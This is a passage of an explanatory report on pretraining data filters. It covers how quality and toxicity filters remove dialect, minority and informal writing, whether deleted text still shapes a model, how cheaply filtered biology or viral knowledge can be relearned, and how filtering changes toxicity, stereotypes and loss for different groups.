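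The study probably understates how many pages by multilingual writers the filters remove, because the researchers had already used one of the four language detectors to exclude pages that were unlikely to be English. They also tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually apply several in a row.

### High quality does not mean harmless

A developer might hope that text resembling Wikipedia would contain little abuse. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested this in their benchmark with two quality classifiers, one with good examples from Wikipedia and the other with good examples from OpenWebText. They checked how the two classified sentences that at least one of their word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful.

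| Good examples | Share of all sentences kept | Share of flagged sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% |

Both classifiers kept most of the flagged sentences, and at a higher rate than sentences in general. (The paper's text gives 93.5% for Wikipedia instead of the table's 90.5%.) As a result, the flagged sentences' share of the text grew by about 6% after filtering with the Wikipedia classifier and 26% with the OpenWebText one.

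The remaining text was not necessarily 26% more abusive, because the word lists also flagged some text by mistake, such as the name Dick and the phrase "married to". News reports and biographies also discuss slavery, crime and sex in respectable prose, which may be why the quality filter kept them. But a filter that keeps flagged sentences more often than others can hardly replace a harm filter.

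The quality classifiers removed a larger share of the mentions of men than of women, whereas the word lists and most toxicity classifiers did the reverse. The OpenWebText classifier removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women, and the Wikipedia classifier removed 15.1% and 12.7%. Women's share of all mentions rose from 21.5% to about 22% with the Wikipedia classifier and nearly 25% with the OpenWebText one. Stranisci and Hardmeier don't explain the difference, though they point out that it can't be a side effect of removing harmful text.

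Some developers use a quality filter in place of a harm filter. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, states that the model's developers did not run their toxicity filter on FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu because an earlier filter had selected these datasets for educational content. This may be more reasonable than relying on resemblance to Wikipedia, since educational value is a stricter test. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting text from 4chan, Gab and misogynist forums than one trained on the broader FineWeb corpus. The filter had presumably removed much similar text. But the FineWeb-Edu model was also worse at predicting ordinary Reddit posts, so the result may reflect a loss of informal writing in general.

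### What current filters count as good text

FineWeb-Edu's classifier is one of the most widely used today. Its developers asked a language model, Llama 3, to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, instead of choosing good examples. They told it to focus on knowledge suitable for primary and middle school so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages. They then trained a small model to imitate these scores and kept pages that scored at least 3, which reduced the data from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion.

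FineWeb-Edu, the filtered версия of FineWeb, has a larger share of pages about education, history and culture, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel. In FineWeb, words for religions often occurred near "dating" and "singles". In FineWeb-Edu, "man" was associated with "king" and "war", and "woman" with "pregnancy" and "cancer". The filter seems to have replaced associations typical of dating sites with ones typical of history and health textbooks.

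The classifier for DCLM, the other common choice, does learn from good examples. According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), these are mostly conversations with GPT-4, and the rest come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier favours pages that resemble a chatbot's answers, rather than the journalism or encyclopaedia articles that GPT-3's filter favoured.

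Both approaches were still in use in late 2026. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes extending both classifiers to other languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes another multilingual filter, whose examples of good text include exam questions, conversations with AI assistants and synthetic instructions. Choosing good text therefore increasingly means choosing which language model to imitate or consult. These models have preferences from their own training data, and Meta had already used a similar educational filter for Llama 3, so the preferences of one generation of models could carry over into the next.

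The tests used to evaluate models also influence which text a classifier prefers. Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages by topic and format and found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours much the same mixture as the one that best prepares a model for MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The developers of a French and English model family had a similar concern. *Gaperon* (2025) describes how they added text from a filter with broader criteria, including accuracy, clarity, depth and general usefulness.

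Other developers combine several scores. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) mentions a system that rates professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. More criteria don't necessarily make a filter fairer, since a score for professionalism could easily count against useful advice in dialect or informal language. Style can also affect a score that is supposed to measure content. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite web pages in the style of Wikipedia, and three educational classifiers gave the new versions higher average scores than the originals.

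### Have researchers repeated the tests?

Deas and colleagues ran 16 filters on African American English, including the classifiers for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM. Thirteen of the 16 scored the dialect lower. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their examples of good text, so a formal reference text does not always put the dialect at a disadvantage, at least on these rather unreliable labels.

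Deas and colleagues also counted the labelled pages in finished corpora. They found that about one page in 3,600 was labelled in a sample of FineWeb, but only one in 113,000 in FineWeb-Edu, a fall of roughly 97%. Many of the labelled pages are song lyrics or lists of search terms, which an educational filter would remove anyway. Even so, very little writing in the dialect can remain in FineWeb-Edu.

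The FineWeb developers found a similar pattern when they measured their models' perplexity on tweets. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. On tweets in African American English, it was 247 for the model trained on FineWeb and 575 for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On White-aligned tweets, it was 99 and 192. The educational filter made both kinds of tweet harder to predict, but it had a larger effect on the African American English ones.

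These tests cover dialect and don't measure how the newer classifiers treat rural schools, home inspectors or writers in Asia. The occupation and region test would be easy to repeat, because Lucy and colleagues released their dataset and FineWeb-Edu's classifier is public. Repeating the school newspaper study would take more work, because another group would have to collect the articles again. Gururangan's team released the scores and census data but withheld the articles because many of the writers were minors.

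## Is removing a text the same as never having provided it?

For a model trained from scratch, deleting a page before training has the same effect as never having collected it. Filtering is therefore a decision about what the model can learn, and so is choosing not to filter. The information in a deleted page may still appear elsewhere in the corpus.

### The argument

A finished model depends on its corpus, on the training procedure, and on some random choices, such as the starting values of its internal numbers and the order of the pages. If T stands for the procedure:

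model = T(corpus, random choices)

Suppose one developer collects a billion pages and then filters out 100 million of them, while a second developer's crawler never visits those 100 million pages and collects only the other 900 million. The two developers now have the same corpus. If they train with the same procedure and the same random choices, they get the same model, apart from tiny differences that can arise when computers split the work among many processors. The deleted pages therefore leave no trace in the first model.

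*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 critique of large language models by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, applies this reasoning to minorities. Its example is "twink", gay slang for a slim young man, which is on the word list used for C4. A developer who deletes every page with such words weakens the influence of websites that gay people built for themselves. The paper argues that if we filter out what marginalised people write, "we fail to provide training data that reclaims slurs" or describes these groups in a positive light.

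Removing a text is the same as never having provided it only under some conditions. A developer who continues training an existing model, as the developers of the Dutch model Fietje did, inherits whatever that model learned from its own corpus. Deleted pages can also influence a model indirectly if the developer builds its vocabulary from unfiltered text or adds text written by another model that learned from those pages. Developers also often replace the deleted pages with others or repeat some of the remaining ones, so the model sees more of other text as well as less of what the filter deleted.

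Teaching a model to refuse requests differs from filtering because it happens after the model has learned from the text. This later training changes what the model writes but may leave most of what it learned in place. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared filtering with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a trained model's processing of a chosen subject. They then trained both kinds of model a little more on Wikipedia articles unrelated to that subject. The suppressed knowledge soon returned in the models with circuit breaking, while the models trained on filtered text showed no more knowledge of the subject than before.

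A developer can also use the removed text to train a model against learning it. *DETER* (2026) describes an experiment in which a filter removed the most medical 20% of a corpus. The researchers used the top quarter of that material for extra training steps that pushed the model away from learning it. Text used this way affects the finished model, so removing it isn't the same as never having provided it.

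### How much of a group's writing remains

If a filter treats groups differently, their shares of the corpus change in a predictable way:

share after filtering = share before filtering × the group's keep rate / the average keep rate

C4's word list removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American English and 6.2% of the White-aligned ones. At those rates, in a hypothetical corpus where 1% of the pages are in the dialect and the rest are White-aligned, the list would keep 0.01 × 58% + 0.99 × 93.8%, or 93.4%, of all pages. The dialect's share would fall from 1% to 1% × 58 / 93.4, or about 0.62%. If the list removed 37% of the dialect pages, the lower rate that Deas and colleagues found in their recount, the share would fall to 0.67%.

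Only the ratio between the keep rates affects the shares. A filter that deletes 90% of every group's pages leaves the shares unchanged, though a small group may have too little text left for a model to learn much from. If a developer trains on a fixed trillion tokens drawn evenly from the corpus, a fall in the dialect's share from 1% to 0.62% cuts its training text from 10 billion tokens to 6.2 billion.

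Developers usually run several filters in a row. Each filter multiplies the group's odds (its share divided by everyone else's) by the group's keep rate divided by everyone else's keep rate. The table starts from a share of 1% and compares filters as uneven as C4's word list with milder ones that keep 90% of the group's pages and 95% of the rest.

| Number of filters | Share with filters like C4's list | Share with milder filters |
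|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62% | 0.95% |
| 2 | 0.38% | 0.90% |
| 3 | 0.24% | 0.85% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.76% |

The table assumes that each filter is as uneven on the text left by earlier filters as it would be on the original text, but real filters overlap. Two filters that would each delete 420 of 1,000 dialect pages on their own could together delete from 420 to 840, depending on how many pages they both flag. If their decisions were independent, they would delete 664. A later filter can also favour dialect pages and offset some of the loss.

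The formula also works in reverse. Deas and colleagues' counts in FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu imply that the educational filter kept pages labelled as African American English at about 1/31 of the average rate.

### What survives deletion

The argument so far is about removing pages, but a developer usually wants to remove their content. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) analyzes this formally using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If a filter removes every harmful sample, the mutual information between those samples and the model's internal numbers is guaranteed to be zero only if the removed texts are independent of the retained ones, and web pages often copy and answer each other. The paper adds that even with full independence, the retained text may teach the model enough to do the same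 task.

The simplest problem is that other copies of a removed text may remain in the corpus, and deleting the exact ones may not be enough. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens. Given the first half of a 50-token passage, the model with 1.6 billion parameters could reproduce the second half exactly for 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, then did the same at other model sizes. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word.

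The cause was near copies. Whenever the researchers looked up one of the surviving passages, they found slightly different versions still in the corpus. Such copies are common for the kind of text that models memorise. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment with another model, found that software licences, which exist in many variants, were especially frequent among the memorised passages. When Liu and colleagues deleted every stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a memorised passage, the models completed only about 1% of the passages, and many of these were patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals.

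These results are compatible with the view that removing a text is the same as never having provided it, since a developer would get the same model from a corpus that had only ever held the near copies. But they suggest that filters affect some writing much more than others. If a filter deletes one page with a famous speech by a civil rights leader, hundreds of other copies and quotations probably remain, while a personal blog post that exists in only one place is lost from the corpus completely.

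Classifiers also wrongly pass some documents, and the model learns from them as usual. Short passages on a removed subject remain in documents about something else, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models can learn effectively from such fragments.

A model may even work out a fact that no remaining text states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) further trained GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, and could name its country and a typical food, without being shown the distances again.

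The experiment made this inference easier than it would be on the web. The model learned from about 5,000 consistent statements for each of five hidden cities, whereas hints about a deleted subject are likely to be scattered and contradictory. The model also failed to learn some of the mathematical functions in another task. But the larger GPT-4 did better on every task the researchers gave to both models. Current models are far more capable than either, so they can probably infer more of what a filter has removed.

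A deleted text also differs from one that nobody ever wrote, because other texts still refer to it. Suppose a woman writes a blog post about marrying her girlfriend, and a word list deletes it for one mild obscenity. A friend who defends the post quotes the obscenity, so the list deletes the defence too. Two politely worded attacks on the post remain, which would not exist if she had never written it. A model trained on the filtered corpus then learns about her wedding only from people who objected to it. C4's list could easily have had such effects. The list removed direct critiques of the listed words along with other uses of them, as Startwords, a journal published at Princeton University, points out.

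### Are filtered models really ignorant?

Researchers have tested this mostly with dangerous scientific knowledge, which is easier to examine than a dialect or an attitude because test questions can have right and wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To remove biology that might help someone make a weapon, they used a language model to extract technical terms from about 24,000 relevant documents. Their stricter filter deleted every document with at least two of these terms, or 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

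They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice biology questions, which are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge that could be misused. A model can score 46% without knowing any biology by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model judges each answer separately. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but on tests of general knowledge and reasoning they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

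The filtered models still answered questions about the missing knowledge well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer before the question. A model that can search the web may therefore read and use pages that a filter kept out of its training data.

Filtering had a smaller effect in an experiment at Anthropic. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions from the same public collection from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, this removed a third of the model's advantage over chance.

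The remaining advantage could come from documents the classifier missed or from inferences based on ordinary science, and some of it may be skill at multiple-choice tests. Chen and colleagues also found that the classifier that was best at sorting example documents did badly in practice. When they added it as a second filtering step, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the dangerous questions than the unfiltered one. The examples were synthetic, and the researchers suspect they differed too much from real web pages. Developers therefore have to train and test a model to learn how a filter affects it.

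The cleanest evidence comes from protein models, which learn to predict missing parts of a protein much as a language model predicts words. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in October, describes an experiment in removing viral proteins from the training data. Databases record which organism a protein comes from, so a filter can find nearly all viral proteins without interpreting any text. The strictest filter also removed other proteins that closely resembled viral ones, the equivalent of deleting near copies of a text, and removed 4.8% of the entries in all.

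Models trained without viral proteins were worse than unfiltered models at predicting those proteins and performed practically the same on others. The gap grew with model size, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, because the unfiltered models improved faster. But the filtered models also improved. In one test, the correlation between the predicted effects of mutations in viral proteins and laboratory results rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, and by 0.071 across the same sizes of filtered model. The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 13 to 60%. They presumably improved because proteins from other organisms follow some of the same rules.

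Most of the drop in prediction performance came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. When the researchers removed only some families from the training data, predictions for the others barely changed. They trained each model only once, so small differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

Further training on the removed families restored nearly all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this training cost between $47 and $79 in computing and slightly reduced performance on other proteins. Larger models cost more to restore, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is only moderately effective and not durable against someone who has the relevant data.

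Researchers disagree about how well this applies to language models. In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement of *Deep Ignorance*, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper's claim is weaker. Its models resisted further training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models with other safeguards could withstand, but the paper adds that this isn't a very large amount and that training for longer would cost little. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering would take less than $100 of computing if suitable text were available. O'Brien and colleagues think finding the text could be the harder part, since the research collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

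Removing neighbouring subjects as well may not make the filtered subject much harder to relearn. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares two small models trained on filtered versions of Wikipedia, one without biology and the other also without medicine, chemistry and earth science. The first relearned biology in 325 training steps and the second in 350. Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of how much a model has already learned about a subject. According to *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, it can also depend on how the model's internal numbers are arranged.

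If filtered material is easy to restore, a later developer might be able to help a group whose writing was removed by teaching the model their dialect without starting again, provided that enough text exists and someone decides to do it. None of these experiments tested that. O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better on precise facts, which occur in relatively few documents, than on general tendencies such as rudeness. A filter could therefore keep a model from learning a minority's history without making it polite about that minority.

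### Is the unfiltered web a neutral baseline?

To call a filter biased, a critic has to compare its output with something. The obvious choice, the corpus before filtering, is already the result of many earlier selections. In an invented example, a group makes up 10% of a language's speakers, writes 4% of its web pages, and accounts for 1% of the pages in a crawl. A filter like C4's word list then reduces that share to 0.62%.

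| Baseline | The group's share | Shortfall after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of the language | 10% | 94% |
| Pages on the web | 4% | 84% |
| Pages in the crawl | 1% | 38% |

The filter adds to the underrepresentation of some groups, but most of it arises before the filter runs. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* describes several causes. Younger people and people in rich countries have better access to the internet. Surveys have found that only 8.8 to 15% of Wikipedia's editors are women or girls. Harassment drives some people off large platforms, and the paper cites cases in which Twitter suspended users who had received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up. Some older people have set up blogs to discuss age discrimination, but a crawler is less likely to find these blogs because few other sites link to them.

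The paper concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in web text than in the population. It infers this from who takes part online and who gets pushed out, without counting the views. Still, the evidence makes it hard to defend the raw web as a fair sample of what people think or how they write. A developer who removes nothing trains the model on every insult as often as it appears in the crawl, which also affects the people insulted.

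Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus can be neutral. In their view, any way of choosing text involves a "language ideology", an often unspoken belief about which kinds of language are proper or valuable. They also argue that the right choice depends on what the model is for. A model that drafts legal documents and one that chats with teenagers need different corpora, and there is "no truly general-purpose corpus" that would suit both.

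Deleting casino spam is an editorial decision that is easy to justify to almost anyone, but deleting half of a dialect needs a much better reason. One possible reason is that filtering is technically necessary because low-quality text makes a model worse. Mohri and colleagues found that this depends on the size of the model and the length of training. Their smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered datasets than on the unfiltered pool, and there was no sign that the unfiltered pool would ever catch up. With larger models, the unfiltered pool eventually gave better results than all the filtered versions, and it overtook them earlier as the models grew. Reaching that point takes a lot of computing, so most developers still have a practical reason to filter. But that reason is to save money, and they could spend some of it on keeping text they have reason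 to value.

A developer can also look for bias without treating the raw web as neutral, by comparing what fraction of each group's harmless writing the filter deletes, as Sap and colleagues did with tweets. If the rates differ, the filter treats the groups unequally, whatever their shares of the web. People still have to agree on what counts as harmless, and the comparison doesn't help groups whose pages the crawler never collected.

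If deleting a page has the same effect on the model as never collecting it, a developer who worries about how a filter's gaps affect those groups should worry as much about gaps in the crawl. The filter's gaps are easier to check, because a developer can save every page the filter deletes and let others inspect the collection, as C4's two versions allowed, whereas nobody can list the pages that a crawler never found.

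## How does filtering change the trained model?

A model trained on text with less abuse writes less abuse. Filtering also makes a model worse at predicting text by and about minorities, and worse at telling abusive text from harmless text. Some researchers therefore argue for leaving toxic text in the corpus and dealing with it later. Most of the evidence comes from models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

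### Less toxic output

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. They trained the first on C4, which its developers had already filtered with the word list. For the other three, the researchers rated every C4 document with Perspective and removed those that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05.

They tested the models on *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, some toxic and some harmless. Each model continued every opening 25 times, and Perspective scored the results. The table gives the chance that at least one of the 25 continuations scored above 0.5. The last row is for the first model with a filter on its output.

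| Training text | Documents kept | After toxic openings | After harmless openings | With no opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| C4, with filtered output | 100% | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A figure of 0.87 is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, not the share of continuations that are toxic. If every toxic opening carried the same risk, a 7.8% chance per continuation would produce 0.87, and a 2.1% chance would produce 0.41. On that assumption, the strictest filter cut the rate of toxic continuations by almost three-quarters. Removing the first 15% of documents lowered the 25-attempt figure for toxic openings by 24 percentage points, and removing another 63% lowered it by only 22 more.

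The output filter did better than any of the training filters, without deleting anything from the corpus. The model generated up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked the first one it rated as almost certainly harmless or, if none qualified, the least toxic of the four. Combining this with the strictest training filter lowered the figure for toxic openings to 0.08. With an output filter, the model may have to generate up to four times as much text, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can switch the filter off. Its classifier can also have the same biases as any other.

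A developer could instead continue training a pretrained model on clean text. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that this makes the model less toxic when it writes without a prompt, but that it still produces toxic text fairly often when given one. This is a reason for developers who filter to do so before pretraining.

### Do people agree with the scores?

This experiment used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the output, so the models could have learned to avoid whatever Perspective scores as toxic. Welbl and colleagues therefore had people rate 300 continuations for each setting, with at least three ratings each. The human ratings of toxicity also fell, in much the same order as the automatic scores, so the reduction was real.

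The raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 across all the models. The two linguistics students in the 2026 audit agreed about as much, although the studies used different measures and asked different questions.

People and Perspective also disagreed more as filtering became stricter. Among continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and after the strongest measures they judged most to be non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations from the most heavily filtered model. Lowering that model's scores further might mainly teach it not to mention gay people.

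The automatic toxicity scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When the researchers prompted the models with tweets, the unfiltered model had, by these scores, a 0.72 chance of a toxic continuation after African American English and 0.59 after White-aligned English. The strictest training filter lowered these to 0.22 and 0.14 but did not close the gap. Human raters, however, gave the unfiltered model's continuations nearly the same average toxicity for both dialects, 0.11 and 0.10. For the filtered model, their averages were 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 continuations in each group, the small differences in the human ratings could easily be due to chance.

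### Worse predictions for some groups

Welbl and colleagues measured each model's loss to find out how much filtering worsened prediction. Loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, so lower loss means better prediction.

With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17 on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 0.90 on those most likely to be. The typical probability of the correct token therefore fell by about 16% on the former and 59% on the latter. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. Its accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Human raters still found its writing almost as grammatical and coherent as it was without filtering. The mildest filter raised loss by only 0.03 on the least toxic documents.

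The researchers then compared loss on Wikipedia sentences about different groups of people. Before filtering, loss was almost the same for text about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised it more for text about female actors. It also raised loss more for text about ethnic minorities in the United States than for text about European Americans. The largest increase was for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted better than text about any other group.

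The unfiltered model already predicted tweets in African American English less well than White-aligned tweets, with losses of 5.53 and 4.77 (perplexities of about 252 and 118). Filtering raised both losses, but it raised the loss on African American English more.

These comparisons are with a model trained on all of C4, not on a random 22% of it. Some of the increase may therefore come from training on less text, which could hurt predictions most for groups that were already rare in the data. The cuts were also much deeper than usual. *Apertus* removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each language it filtered, and Dolma's hate and obscenity filters removed 5.5 to 7.3% of the text. Even DeepMind's mildest cut removed 15% of a corpus that had already been filtered with a word list. Lighter filters probably cause the same kind of harm, but it should be smaller.

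Loss can also understate bias, and Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on output. Suppose a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then gives any text at least ε times its original probability, because discarding other texts can only raise the share of those that remain. For a text of *n* tokens, this means:

increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε) / *n*

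If a filter accepted 1 in 100 texts about female actors and all other texts, ε would be 0.01 and −ln(ε) about 4.6. Over a text of 500 tokens, loss could rise by at most 0.009 per token, even though the model would hardly ever write about female actors. The proof doesn't cover filtered training data, but the researchers think the same concern applies there. A large difference in loss is good evidence of bias, but a model may still be biased when the difference is small.

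### What the evidence on dialect tested

Another 2021 paper often cited on this point, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues), tried four ways of making GPT-2 medium less toxic. OpenAI had already trained that model, so the paper didn't test the effect of filtering pretraining data.

Only one of the four methods changes the model's training data, by adding further training on harmless online comments. The others act while the model writes. One uses a classifier to adjust the model's internal state, another (GeDi) combines the model's predictions with those of a smaller model, and the last generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic. Wang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence about detoxifying training datasets, but this description fits only the first method, which changes the data for later training rather than for pretraining.

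Xu and colleagues compared harmless tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and also collected tweets that mention minorities. Perplexity rose for all of the tweets, but more for those in African American English and those that mention minorities. For example, adjusting the model's internal state multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. GeDi's strongest setting, which few people would want to use, raised that ratio to almost 400.

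The researchers also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with the original model's. All four methods reduced toxicity. The continuations were worse after African American English than after White-aligned English, especially at staying on the subject. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on the subject half as often when the tweet was in African American English. They rated every method's continuations as less fluent than the original model's, except those from further training on harmless comments, the method closest to filtering.

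Xu and colleagues attribute the harm to the labelled comments used in all four methods, because dialect and the names of minorities appear too often in comments labelled "toxic". A pretraining filter based on similar comments has the same fault, so their results are evidence that it would also do harm, though they don't show how much.

Quality filters may be a bigger problem than toxicity filters. *SLAyiNG* (2025) examined how well a 1-billion-parameter model trained on Dolma predicts slang used by queer people. The model was better at predicting terms with higher quality scores, but its predictions had no significant relationship with the scores from Dolma's toxicity filter. The paper suggests that quality filters may be why such slang is missing from the data. The evidence is only a correlation, and polished sentences may be easier to predict. But the result fits the FineWeb developers'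 finding that an educational filter more than doubled perplexity on tweets in African American English.

### Filtering can also reduce stereotypes

There is also evidence that filtering makes a model less likely to prefer stereotypes. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models on a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a 13-year-old may have heard. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype.

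Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the model's preference for stereotypes and slightly harmed its command of language. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed its language about as much but reduced the preference less. This makes it fairly clear that removing toxic sentences in particular reduced the preference, at least in a very small model. The researchers also had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, which preserved nearly all the text but reduced the bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the rewriting introduced the larger model's own biases.

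These results are compatible with DeepMind's. A filtered model may produce fewer stereotypes about a group but process that group's dialect less well, so a developer has to test for both.

### Writing toxicity and recognising it

Developers sometimes want a model that can recognise abuse, for instance to moderate a forum. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They rebuilt C4 without its word list to test the list alongside Perspective. After pretraining, they trained the models on labelled examples of hateful and offensive text and tested how well the models identified other examples.

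The table gives average changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| What the filter removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Success at recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least toxic documents | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
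| Documents with a word on C4's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

Filtering made the models less likely to write toxic text and less able to recognise it. Longpre and colleagues conclude that developers should prioritise recognition during pretraining and reduce toxic output by other means. Their figures also suggest that light filtering does little harm to recognition. With a threshold of 0.5, toxic output fell by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. Recognition dropped seriously only at the stricter threshold of 0.3, and mostly on the hardest test, which people had written to fool classifiers and where the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

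Success at answering questions unrelated to toxicity fell by 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5 and by 2.7% at 0.3. The researchers note that the smaller amount of text may explain this. They trained each model only once, so differences of 1 or 2% may be partly due to chance.

The last row makes it possible to compare the word list with a Perspective filter, which the audit of C4 did not do. The word list removed 21.4% of the text and reduced toxic output by 25.6%. Judging by the rows for 0.7 and 0.5, a Perspective filter that removed the same amount of text would have reduced toxic output by about 32%. The comparison favors Perspective because it was also used to score the output, but it still suggests that the word list removes more text than necessary for the reduction it achieves.

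Some of the benefit goes to the groups that abusive text targets. Longpre and colleagues' tests included prompts about gender, race and religion that were designed to provoke hostile continuations. The model trained on unfiltered data wrote something toxic 3.9% of the time, compared with 2.3% when the data was filtered with the word list and 1.2% when it was filtered with the classifier at a threshold of 0.3.

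Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxic output. The researchers scored pages with the quality classifier behind two Google models, which used Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its examples of good text. Models trained without the low-scoring pages wrote more toxic text, as might be expected from Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that quality filters keep most sentences flagged as harmful. But removing the highest-scoring pages instead also increased toxic output, so resemblance to the good examples can't be the whole explanation. Books may be part of it, since they score high for quality but contain a lot of profanity and sex, and leaving them out of the Pile reduced toxic output by 6.2%.

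The quality filter improved question answering, mostly at its mildest setting. Keeping 91% of C4 raised the average score by 2.5%, while keeping 46% raised it by only 0.7%. According to Wang and colleagues, Leo Gao had already found in a 2021 paper on quality filtering that aggressive filtering can make models like GPT-3 worse at a wide range of tasks, because resemblance to a few chosen sources is a poor measure of usefulness. Mohri and colleagues add that Gao suspected an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

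### The case for keeping toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that including some toxic text in the training data makes a model easier to clean up. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0 and 25% of the total. They kept the amount of C4 text constant and trained each version twice.

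Their reasoning is geometric. A model represents many concepts as directions in the space of its internal numbers. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept *j*:

entanglement of *i* = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, for all *j* other than *i*

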